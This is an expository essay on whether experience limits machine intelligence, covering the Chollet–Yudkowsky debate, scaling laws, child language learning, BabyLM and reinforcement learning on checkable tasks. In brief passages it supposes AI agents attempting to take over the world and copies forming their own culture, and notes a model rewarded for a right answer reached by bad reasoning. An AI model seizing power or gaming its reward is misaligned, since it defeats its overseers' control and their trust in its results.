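The forecaster that always predicts 73 percent does extremely well on one coin and terribly on the others. Laplace's rule starts with no information about the bias, yet finishes only four bits behind that forecaster on the forecaster's best coin. On the fair coin, where there is nothing to learn, Laplace's rule loses only four bits to the forecaster that never learns. So a general rule does give up some bits, as the theorem requires, but very few compared with what it gains when there is a pattern. On the repeating sequence, a person who noticed the pattern after nine tosses would need about nine bits for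 those tosses and almost none for the other 191.

*Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, is at the far end of Yudkowsky's scale. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of *L* bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so simple explanations count for more. Each new observation eliminates the programs that predicted something else. If a 50-bit program generates the sequence, the total penalty never exceeds 50 bits, even over a billion tosses. On the repeating sequence, Laplace's rule would incur a penalty of about 0.9 bits per toss forever. Nobody can build a complete Solomonoff inductor, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, including some that never finish.

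The scale shows that a learner can in principle be much more general than a person, though not that anyone can build such a machine, and even the ideal learner has to see some data before it can predict anything. But this is enough to refute Chollet's use of the theorem, which also applies to people, who are still more general than octopuses. A commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a thread on the forum LessWrong about the essay, remarked that by Chollet's standard even an ideal AI would be "highly specialized" in the problem of being itself. If every possible mind counts as specialized, calling a mind specialized doesn't tell us how capable it can be.

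The weaker claim that abilities don't all rise together, especially in machines, has held up better. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity, and predicts that even the most capable AI will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever as saying that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This unevenness makes a machine's strengths harder to predict, but doesn't limit how capable it can become.

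### Bodies, senses and upbringing

Chollet doubted that a newborn human brain placed in the body of an octopus would survive more than a few days, because human brains come with built-in expectations about hands, mouths and eyes. He also wrote that feral children, who grow up without human company, never acquire human intelligence.

Yudkowsky replied that built-in expectations can be rigid or flexible. A forecaster that always gives heads a 73 percent chance can never learn that a coin lands heads only 7 percent of the time. Laplace's rule gives the same first forecast if its counts start at 72 heads and 26 tails, but that forecast would fall to 13 percent after 1,000 tosses with 70 heads, and to under 8 percent after 10,000 tosses at the same rate. The part of the brain that controls movement could be rigid or flexible too. Only an experiment can settle which, and Yudkowsky saw no reason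 why the answer should limit a machine. People have learned to drive cars and fly airplanes, which their ancestors never did, and they could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console.

His answer on feral children is that children have always grown up around other people, so evolution never had to produce a brain that could develop without company. The failure of feral children therefore shows that human brains need human company, but not how much information that company supplies. It also doesn't show whether engineers could build a mind that needs less, since they have built wheeled vehicles even though no animal evolved wheels.

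Chollet is right that a mind needs some surroundings to learn from, but it does not follow that a better brain is useless without a new body. One LessWrong commenter compared this second claim to saying that a faster processor can't speed up a computer unless the owner also buys a new keyboard. A faster processor does speed up most programs, though not one that spends its time waiting for someone to type.

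A different argument about bodies is still being made. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) argues that human thought draws on hunger, pain, fear and desire, and that cameras and mechanical limbs would not give a machine these experiences. Language models learn from finished texts, which leave out the images and hunches that led to them. Einstein, for example, said that words seemed to play no part in his thinking.

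Defenders of current AI, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, call the demand for a body a human-centered bias, since people would still consider an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio. The blog replies that bodies matter because a general intelligence has to receive feedback from its environment and adapt to it. Feedback is a more useful standard than having a body, because software can get feedback without one, as a program already does when it runs its own code and reads the error messages.

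Mathematics is a test of Klainerman's argument. By the time he wrote, in the fall of 2026, OpenAI had announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and many more proofs had followed. Machines evidently don't need hunger or fear to solve problems that generations of mathematicians couldn't. Klainerman accepts that many of the new proofs are correct, but he thinks the creative core of mathematics is inventing concepts. Niels Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, with a theory of symmetry that transformed algebra. Klainerman doubts that a machine will invent concepts as Galois did. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects machines to propose new conjectures and insightful definitions within a few years, so this disagreement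 may be settled soon.

### What very high IQs show

Chollet argued that if brains were what mattered, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and gain extraordinary power. Aaronson answered by citing von Neumann, Newton and Einstein.

One participant in the LessWrong thread pointed out that most people with IQs above 150 never win a Nobel Prize or anything like it. But measuring what IQ adds requires comparing success rates between groups, which Chollet's argument doesn't do. If scores follow the usual bell curve, only about one person in 2,300 has an IQ above 150. If this group won just 10 percent of the prizes, its members would be about 230 times as likely to win one as their share of the population would predict, even though nearly all of them would never win.

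Yudkowsky's main objection is that people are too alike for the comparison to reveal much. Einstein's brain was not 100 times as large as anyone else's, or 10,000 times as fast, and he could not have had a complicated new mental ability that other people lack entirely. If such an ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favor them. Nearly everyone must therefore share the same complex mental machinery, and people differ mainly in smaller ways. Yudkowsky compares them to cars of the same make and model with slightly different engines and ornaments.

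This reply weakens Chollet's premise but doesn't establish the opposite. Small differences between people may bring modest gains, but the human range is too narrow to show whether large differences would bring large gains or the gains would level off.

Yudkowsky therefore widened the comparison to include chimpanzees. He argued that anyone who claims no mind can greatly surpass people should explain why the same argument doesn't prove that people can't greatly surpass chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their bodies and surroundings, and neither the smartest nor the least intelligent of them has built a rocket.

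The forum essay *Limits to Learning*, which mentions the language model GPT-4 and so dates from 2023 or later, answers the challenge most directly, by denying that the gap between individuals is real. It argues that people and chimpanzees have nearly the same individual intelligence, but that people are born with an urge to imitate and so collect what earlier generations discovered. It adds that even a cat's brain could probably match GPT-4 at language if someone could set the strengths of its connections directly. A chimpanzee's brain, it notes, has about a third as many synapses as a human's, but still far more than ChatGPT has parameters.

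A brain can have enough synapses and still have no way to learn language, just as a computer can run enough operations per second and still lack the right program. The appeal to imitation also weakens the argument it is meant to support, because an inborn urge to imitate is part of the prior. If that one difference let people learn vastly more from the world than chimpanzees do, then a change in the learner had an enormous effect. The cultural evidence explains how people came to surpass chimpanzees, but gives no reason to think that the next improvement in learning would matter less.

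### Some experience or a great deal

Chollet concludes that a superhuman brain would gain little in our world. Yudkowsky thinks this conclusion confuses needing some experience with needing a lot. Everyone agrees that a learner has to observe something before it can solve a particular problem, but that doesn't show that it needs thirty years of observation rather than three days.

Yudkowsky's main example was AlphaGo Zero, then only two months old. No human, however gifted, could invent the whole art of Go alone and then beat the masters, but the program had done so in three days. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between learning Go and learning how to reason or do science, and asked why a more general successor couldn't surpass human knowledge in those fields too. He added that humanity had also developed science without an outside teacher.

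*Limits to Learning* draws a distinction that Yudkowsky couldn't see between self-play, which gave AlphaGo Zero practically unlimited data, and the real world, where data is limited. Physicists once collected new data in their backyards, but now they need machines that cost billions. The essay also cites *scaling laws*, formulas that relate a language model's error to its size and the amount of text it has trained on. According to the author, they show that a larger model gets more from the same data, but with diminishing returns, so adding data soon helps more than enlarging the model further. The essay argues that anyone who attempts something truly new, such as taking over the world, would have to fail repeatedly first, because there is no other way to find out what works.

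The distinction is sound, and Yudkowsky's reference to civilization doesn't remove it. Civilization did generate its own experience, which proves that minds can advance without a teacher. But it did so over thousands of years in the physical world, where, unlike in Go, much of the time went into waiting for results such as the slow effects of bad manioc.

Other parts of the essay are less convincing. The author asks whether readers would rather have an IQ of 200 or early access to every research paper of the next fifty years, and expects many to choose the papers. They probably would, but those papers contain fifty years of other people's thinking as well as their data, so the choice doesn't separate the two. The author also discusses the Moon landings, which Yudkowsky had used to show that human intelligence works far from the conditions it evolved in. The astronauts had trained exhaustively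 in simulators, and the engineers had money to build rockets that failed. The landings therefore took a lot of experience, but people were able to decide which experience they needed and get it on Earth, before anyone had been to the Moon.

The essay accepts that a machine can be more intelligent than a person. It also describes large groups of AI agents as a serious danger, because engineers can copy agents easily and the copies could develop a culture of their own. If people's power comes from culture, a machine that can share everything it learns with a million copies might benefit more from culture than people do.

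Yudkowsky doubted that groups of people are as powerful as Chollet believed. In 1999 Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with advice from four strong players. Their thousands of brains together didn't match one slightly better brain, presumably because people can exchange thoughts only through slow speech and writing. One game is little evidence, though, and Kasparov had himself absorbed centuries of chess culture. The result is also compatible with Henrich's experiment, because groups are good at preserving and improving a technique over generations but much worse at combining their intelligence on a single problem.

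Chollet had also written that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment in which AI researchers think a thousand times faster but their computers don't. He guessed that progress might become 50 times as fast, whereas computers a thousand times as fast would speed up today's research by a factor of five at most. By Amdahl's law, a factor of 50 requires thinking to take 98 percent of the original time, and a factor of five requires computing to take 80 percent, so both can't be true of the same fixed schedule. Yudkowsky expected the fast researchers to change the schedule by choosing smaller experiments that finish sooner, which is plausible, but neither he nor Chollet had measured how much this would speed up research.

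### What the two sides left open

Yudkowsky said he was only trying to show that Chollet's arguments fail, not to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion, and he mostly succeeded. But he still needed evidence that important problems outside games can be solved with little new experience, or with experience that machines can easily produce. He also agreed with Chollet that science had recently progressed at a roughly steady pace, even though the number of scientists had grown. He blamed badly run institutions, while Chollet attributed it to a law that applies to all self-improving systems, and we can't tell who is right from the steady pace alone.

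Chollet compared people with one another, but people are all nearly the same kind of learner. He needed evidence from very different learners given the same experience. Finding that much larger or faster machines learned no more than smaller ones from the same experience would support him.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a position between them in a blog post that December. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals changed history, and mentioned the sad life of the child prodigy William James Sidis. He expected programs to get perfect scores on IQ tests soon, but didn't think this would matter much. But he rejected Chollet's claim that progress is steady. He argued that science has accelerated because each advance supplies tools for the next, as when quantum physics led to better computers, which then helped physicists.

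Barak also thought that simulating a larger, faster population of average people would speed up discovery. But he expected progress to come mainly from better tools, and saw little use in treating computers as a new species with minds like ours. He worried more about people deploying powerful technology whose behavior they can't predict. Such technology could do great harm whether or not anyone calls it intelligent.

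## Learning from humanity's written record, 2020 to 2026

Testing Chollet's argument requires giving different learners the same experience. Developers of language models have come close to this by training networks of many sizes on similar text and measuring how well each predicts what comes next. The results fit the experience argument better than those from games do, as long as every learner is the same kind of network.

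### The Chinchilla law

A language model's error is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens of a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An error of 2 is equivalent, on average, to choosing among e², or about 7.4, equally likely tokens.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's error in predicting text falls predictably as the network grows. They advised developers with ten times the compute to make the network 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Most of the large models that followed were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

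Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was too little. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Then they fitted a formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The terms have separate meanings:

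- E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable, like the tosses of a coin.
- A/Nᵃ is the extra error that comes from using a network of limited size.
- B/Dᵇ is the extra error that comes from training on a limited amount of text, for a limited number of steps.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget can train a larger model only by using less text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that as the budget grows, model size and the amount of text should grow in proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, had used about the same compute, with four times the parameters and about a fifth of the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, including by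 more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a large set of exam questions.

The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce them. They worked at the research group Epoch AI and did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colors of the dots in a published graph. The constants fitted those dots badly, for two reasons. Hoffmann's team had rounded b down from 0.2849, which inflates the last term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. Its fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values. The corrected formula is:

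L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Before the correction, the constants implied a ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, even though Chinchilla had used 20 and the team's other methods also gave about 20. The new constants agree with those methods. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained on extra text is cheaper to run.

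### An infinitely large model with a fixed library

If N is infinite, the second term disappears and the lowest possible error is E + B/Dᵇ. With a trillion tokens, D^0.3658 is about 24,500, so the last term is 2085.43/24,500, or 0.085, and the error is 1.90. With 100 million tokens, roughly the number of words a young person has encountered, D^0.3658 is 844 and the error is 4.29. The table compares these cases with two real models, using the corrected constants.

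| Model | Error from limited size | Error from limited text | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Infinitely large, 1 trillion tokens | 0 | 0.085 | 1.90 |
| Infinitely large, 100 million tokens | 0 | 2.471 | 4.29 |

Evidence from language models supports the argument that experience limits intelligence. Giving Gopher an infinitely large network but no extra text would reduce its error by only 0.05. Chinchilla got half that improvement with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, by training on more text. For this kind of learner, the amount of text limits performance however large the network is.

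The last row shows why the result doesn't extend to all learners. An error of 4.29 is equivalent to choosing among 73 equally likely tokens, compared with fewer than seven for the infinite model trained on a trillion tokens. A model with that error could hardly write a coherent paragraph, yet people learn to speak and write fluently from about as many words as it was trained on. The exact figure is unreliable because the smallest training run behind the formula used 50 times as much text. The original unrounded constants give 3.85, which is also very poor.

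So B and b describe how much one type of network learns from its text when engineers train it in one particular way. They also change with the text. When *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the same formula to models trained on Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written textbooks and stories, b was 0.874, more than twice the corrected Chinchilla value. The formula may not be the best one, either. In *Skaling* (2026), a formula that links the effects of size and text mostly made better predictions for training runs it had not been fitted to. A learner that worked more like a child would need different constants, and perhaps a different formula.

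### Words heard and words read

Language models learn from far more words than children do. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, cite evidence that by the age of five, after about 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) puts the training text of many current models at 10¹² to 10¹³ words.

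| Learner | Language experience |
|---|---|
| Child by age 3 | at most 30 to 40 million words |
| Child by age 5 | about 50 million words |
| Child by age 13 | about 16 to 160 million words, if the monthly rate stays the same |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion tokens |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion tokens |
| Many models in 2026 | 1 to 10 trillion words |

A current model has therefore been trained on 20,000 to 200,000 times as many words as a five-year-old has heard. It has also learned far more chemistry and law than any five-year-old, so the ratio overstates how much more efficiently the child learns. Comparing them on grammar is fairer, because a five-year-old has learned most of it.

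Frank found that children also get better at learning as they go. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank pictures each word as a bucket that fills a little every time the child hears the word, until the child can say it. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to *t*^κ, where *t* is the child's age. If each hearing added the same amount, κ would be 1 and doubling the age would double the odds. Parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese gave average values of κ between 10.6 and 13.3. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500.

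Frank then trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on up to 24 million words of recorded speech to children. The models' κ stayed around 1, meaning that later words added no more to their learning than earlier ones. He suggests that children's learning speeds up partly because their memory and processing mature, and partly because the words they know help them work out new ones. These causes can't be separated using the reports, which also reflect how well a child can pronounce words.

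Language models eventually learn to pick up a new pattern from a few examples in their input. But according to research cited in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the internal mechanism for this appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, far more language than a child hears before starting to learn words quickly.

### A child's ration of words

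The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, invites researchers to narrow this gap by training a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) that since 2025 the rules have also limited how much a model reads in total, usually to about ten passes over the text. Before that, teams with more computing power could gain an advantage by making hundreds of passes, which no child gets.

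The main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one, so guessing scores 50 percent. Individual people score close to 90 percent. The best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after training on 100 million.

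GPT-2 scored 75 percent after training on 100 million words. GPT-BERT did better with a tenth of the text, because its designers changed the network and trained it to fill in missing words as well as predict the next one. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since GPT-BERT competed before the limit on repeated passes and used a different selection of text. But it is consistent with the Atari results, in which a better method got far more out of the same experience.

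The models do much worse on the kinds of sentence that linguists consider most revealing. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. A learner that moved the first "is" instead would produce "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children settle on a rule based on the structure of the sentence, while models trained on speech to children tend to follow the order of the words. On a benchmark of such constructions, GPT-2 scored 65 percent after 10 million words, and on forming questions it did barely better than chance even after 50 million.

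In the 2025 challenge, no entry in the 100-million-word category beat the organizers' baseline models, which included GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner. More training compute didn't reliably help in either main category. Entries that combined text with images also failed to beat their baselines, although Charpentier and colleagues say the image data supplied to competitors may have held these entries back. So nobody has yet shown in this competition that the lack of visual information in text explains the gap.

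Gains in 2026 were steady but small. On September 8, the best model in the 10-million-word category averaged 42.25 over nine measures (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026), compared with 37.38 for the official GPT-2 baseline (*Looped GPT-BERT*, 2026). An AI research system called Qiushi Engine designed and tested the top model. The ten models that Yang and colleagues compare scored 67 to 73 percent on BLiMP, and close to chance on questions about everyday physical actions. With 100 million words, the best English grammar score in the new multilingual competition was 80.75 percent in May (*Right Tool, Right Job*, 2026).

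A transcript also leaves out much of what a child uses to understand speech. A child who hears "put it there" can see what "it" is and where "there" is. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on words recorded by cameras that followed individual children aged 6 to 36 months. With more words, the models' grammar improved acceptably, but their grasp of meaning and knowledge of the world improved less than in models trained on machine-written text.

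### Whether evolution counts as training

Some people think the comparison is unfair because hundreds of millions of years of evolution have already trained a newborn's brain, and a child's few years of listening only complete that training. A language model starts from random parameters, so it has to do in one training run what evolution and childhood did together.

Noam Chomsky made a related argument about grammar in 1965. The sentences a child hears are consistent with infinitely many grammars, yet children arrive at the same complex rules. Chomsky concluded that children must be born with constraints that exclude most of the alternatives. Some researchers think large language models refute him, because the models seem to have no such constraints and still learn grammar. Bazin and colleagues disagree, because the models need far more text than a human could encounter, and they fall short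 when trained on only as much language as a child gets. They add that this failure doesn't prove Chomsky right, since another general-purpose learner might succeed.

The human genome holds about six billion bits, which limits what evolution can have passed on. Chinchilla's parameters, at 16 bits each, take up nearly 200 times as much, and no gene contains any English or Japanese. Evolution therefore can't have given children anything like the store of facts and phrases that a language model gets from its training text.

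A few well-chosen bits of built-in information can save a learner a great deal of experience. "Rules apply to the structure of a sentence, not the order of its words" is a short instruction, and a child born with a tendency to follow it would never have to rule out the wrong way of forming questions. Evolution could also have supplied a better method of learning and an interest in faces and voices. These are all priors, and their closest equivalent in AI is engineers' choice of a network's design and training method. Turing drew a similar parallel when he compared the designer of a child machine to natural selection.

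Evolution is therefore not pretraining as the term is used for language models, where it means training on a huge body of text before any fine-tuning. But evolution does explain part of the human advantage, and the large effect of such a small prior is evidence against the claim that only experience matters.

Another way to compare people and machines is by how much computation they need to learn. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much as people. They use the researcher Ajeya Cotra's figure of 10²⁴ FLOP for the learning a person does by adulthood, and assume that training a future GPT-6 would take about 10²⁹ FLOP. If GPT-6 were as capable as a person, the ratio would be 100,000.

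Each part of this comparison is uncertain. The human figure matches Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation, added up over a person's first thirty years. His plausible range extends a hundredfold in either direction, so the gap could be from a thousandfold to ten millionfold. The authors were also guessing at the compute and ability of a model that did not yet exist. A language model also doesn't learn the same things as a person. It may have learned more law than any judge and still be wrong about how a stack of plates will fall.

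MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the brain looks "drastically undertrained". If the Chinchilla law, which gives the best balance between size and data for AI models, also held for brains, the best amount of data for a brain would be about 10,000 times what a person gets in a lifetime. That would support Chollet's view that people are limited more by experience than by brain power. However, the law may not apply to brains, and it badly underestimates what people learn from 100 million words.

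### How much text is left

If machines need so much text, they may run out of it. Epoch AI estimates that about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text are good enough for training, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) forecasts that models will use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue, or slightly earlier if developers train small models on extra text. In 2022, the same researchers expected high-quality text to run out by 2026. Fortune (2024) reports that they moved the date later partly because developers had learned to use their data better, including by training on the same sources several times.

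Late 2026 is at the start of that window, but a model trained on 10 trillion words has used only about 4 percent of the estimated stock. The largest developers mostly keep their totals secret, so some models may have used considerably more.

The Chinchilla law also gives a rough estimate of how much the remaining text would help. Going from 10 trillion tokens to all 300 trillion would reduce the error due to limited text from 0.037 to 0.011. That is about the same improvement as the step from Gopher to Chinchilla, which was useful but far from revolutionary. The calculation extends the law to hundreds of times more data than it was fitted to, so it only suggests that returns from text were already diminishing before the supply ran short.

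Developers can stretch the supply of training text by repeating it or by having a model write more. BabyLM results from before the limit on passes show that repetition helps up to a point. Yang and colleagues compared exact repetition with restating the same content in different words. The two methods taught models to use context differently, and the better method depended on the kind of relationship the model had to follow. Short restatements also left room in the word budget for other material, and the team used them to build its first leading model.

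Machine-written text, usually called synthetic data, is harder to judge. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) points out that nobody can reliably check its quality on open-ended subjects, and that it is less varied than human writing. It also can't contain observations that the model never received. A model that writes a thousand essays about a drug won't discover a side effect that no patient has reported. But it can spell out consequences that its sources left implicit, or explain an idea in a form that a smaller model can learn from more easily.

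A small model trained on synthetic text can look more sample-efficient than it is. If a larger model wrote the text after training on trillions of words, some of that experience reaches the small model secondhand. Children benefit in the same way when a teacher condenses centuries of mathematics into a school year. The most advanced models have no better teacher, so synthetic text helps them most where something other than the model can check it, as a computer can check a proof.

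### Whether imitation stops at the human level

Training on more human text might still produce only human-level ability. A language model is trained to predict what people write, including their mistakes, so it seems a perfect model would be exactly as good as the people who wrote its training text.

One reason a model trained on people's writing could surpass any one of them is that they know different things. No chemist has read every paper in chemistry, let alone the legal and medical literature, and a model that imitates the right expert on each subject has a wider range than any individual. That would meet the demanding standard of equaling the best person in every field, but it wouldn't make the model better than those people at their own work.

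Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a model trained to imitate people could outperform them. Using about a billion games from the chess site Lichess, they trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The models learned only to predict the next character in a text record of each game's moves and result, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The team then rated each model over 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500.

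The result depends on a setting called *temperature*, which controls how strongly a model favors its most likely output. At temperature 1, the model picks each move as often as it predicts people would. At a lower temperature *T*, it raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose 40 percent of players find the best move in some position and the other 60 percent divide evenly among six different mistakes. At temperature 1, the model plays the best move 40 percent of the time, as often as the players do. At temperature 0.5, the model squares the probabilities, giving 0.16 for the best move and 0.01 for each mistake, so it plays the best move 73 percent of the time. Near temperature zero, it almost always plays the best move. Lowering the temperature works much like taking a vote among the players, which the best move wins because the mistakes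 are split six ways.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their simplified setting, a model that imitates experts at temperature 1 can never beat the best of them, because an average can't exceed the highest value in it. Lowering the temperature can lift the model above the best expert because it favors the most common answer, and this works even when most of the experts know nothing about the question. If one expert in ten knows the answer and the other nine guess among four options, the experts give the right answer 32.5 percent of the time on average and each wrong one 22.5 percent. A model trained on experts from many fields could therefore outdo each of them overall.

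In the chess experiment, low temperature made the model trained on players rated up to 1000 only slightly better in most positions. Stockfish's estimate of its average chance of winning rose from 37.8 to about 40 percent. But in a few positions it gained more than five percentage points, probably because it avoided the blunders that decide games between weak players. Lower temperatures also improved language models' answers on a reading test.

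The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Stronger players' moves were less varied, at least in the common positions the team could measure, so there was less random error to average out. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes extra mistakes, but a 2000 player also knows things that a 1500 player doesn't.

A vote also makes shared errors worse. If 60 percent of players make the same mistake, the model at low temperature makes it nearly every time. The same would happen with a false medical belief that most doctors hold. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability. Averaging can make a model more reliable than the people it learned from, but a move that none of them would consider gets no votes. AlphaGo Zero could find such moves because it learned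 which of its own moves led to wins, rather than which moves people prefer.

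## Learning by trial and error beyond the human record, 2024 to 2026

A language model can also learn from the results of its own attempts, as AlphaGo Zero did. Since 2024, developers have trained models this way on problems whose answers a computer can check. If a line of reasoning leads to the right answer, the training makes the model more likely to use it again, even if hardly anyone would have written it.

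### Silver and Sutton's era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argued that most future progress in AI would come from this kind of learning. David Silver was a key developer of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton invented several of the basic algorithms of reinforcement learning. Sutton was already known for his 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson" of AI research. The essay's central claim, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, is that the biggest advances have come from machines that improve themselves using a lot of compute and little built-in knowledge.

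Silver and Sutton give several reasons why human data limits machines. Developers have already used most of the best data, or soon will. The data can't include theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. When people rate a plan without seeing how it turns out, a model trained on their ratings can't learn that a plan they dislike would have worked. A model's reasoning also inherits human mistakes. A model trained on the ideas of five thousand years ago might have explained the world by spirits, and one trained three hundred years ago by Newton's mechanics. To correct such errors, a learner has to make predictions and compare them with what happens.

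They want machines to learn continuously for months or years instead of through short, separate conversations. The machines would act on the world through software, instruments or robots, and their rewards would come from measured results. For example, a health assistant could follow someone's sleep and activity for months and learn which advice helped. The person would still set the goal, and could correct the assistant if it was improving the wrong measurement.

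Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and then generated about 100 million more through its own attempts. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored one point below a gold medal. People had first translated the problems into formal language.

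Silver and Sutton accept the experience argument's claim that experience drives ability, but reject its claim that machines will run short of experience. Their evidence comes mostly from games and mathematics, where a computer can score an attempt in seconds, and the health assistant was only a proposal. Silver has since left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, a company based on these ideas. The blog post *Era of Experience* (2026) puts the company's reported first funding round at around a billion dollars.

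### How a checked answer trains a model

A *verifiable task* is one whose answers can be checked cheaply and automatically. Suppose a model has to find how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or 6. There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, but eight numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. A simplified version of a common training method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, works like this:

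1. The model writes eight solutions. They differ because it picks tokens partly at random. Two solutions arrive at 33. Four arrive at 41 because they count the shared multiples twice, and two arrive at 37 because they subtract the multiples of 24 instead of 12.
2. A program compares each answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The program subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each reward. The correct solutions now have a score of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
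4. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these scores.
5. The model moves on to other problems, and the process repeats many thousands of times.

DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that a model trained by trial and error, without worked examples, had improved its score on a difficult American high-school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

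Learning from rewards alone is slow, as Turing warned. In this kind of training, a solution thousands of tokens long gives the model at most one bit of information, but the model can still learn because it can make millions of attempts.

The model also learns nothing from a problem too hard for it. If all eight of its solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the parameters don't change. A model can also be rewarded for reaching the correct answer, 33, by bad reasoning, though a proof checker such as Lean prevents this by checking every step.

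### New ability or more reliable ability

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning creates new ability, because it can strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model solves a problem in one attempt with probability *p*, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The table uses made-up figures for two problems to show how training can raise a model's score when it gets one attempt per problem but lower it when it gets many.

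| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The study found that, across several families of models and on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better than the original models when given one or a few attempts but worse when given many. The original models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model added new kinds of reasoning. These results favor the experience argument, because practice alone made the models more consistent, while experience from outside extended what they could do.

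One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts can get some answers right by luck. In the competition DeepSeek used, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23 percent chance of including the right one. Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied in June 2025 with a measure that counts a correct answer only if another AI model judges the reasoning correct too. On that measure, the trained model stayed ahead even with many attempts. Luck is a weaker explanation for the programming results, because a random program almost never passes a set of tests.

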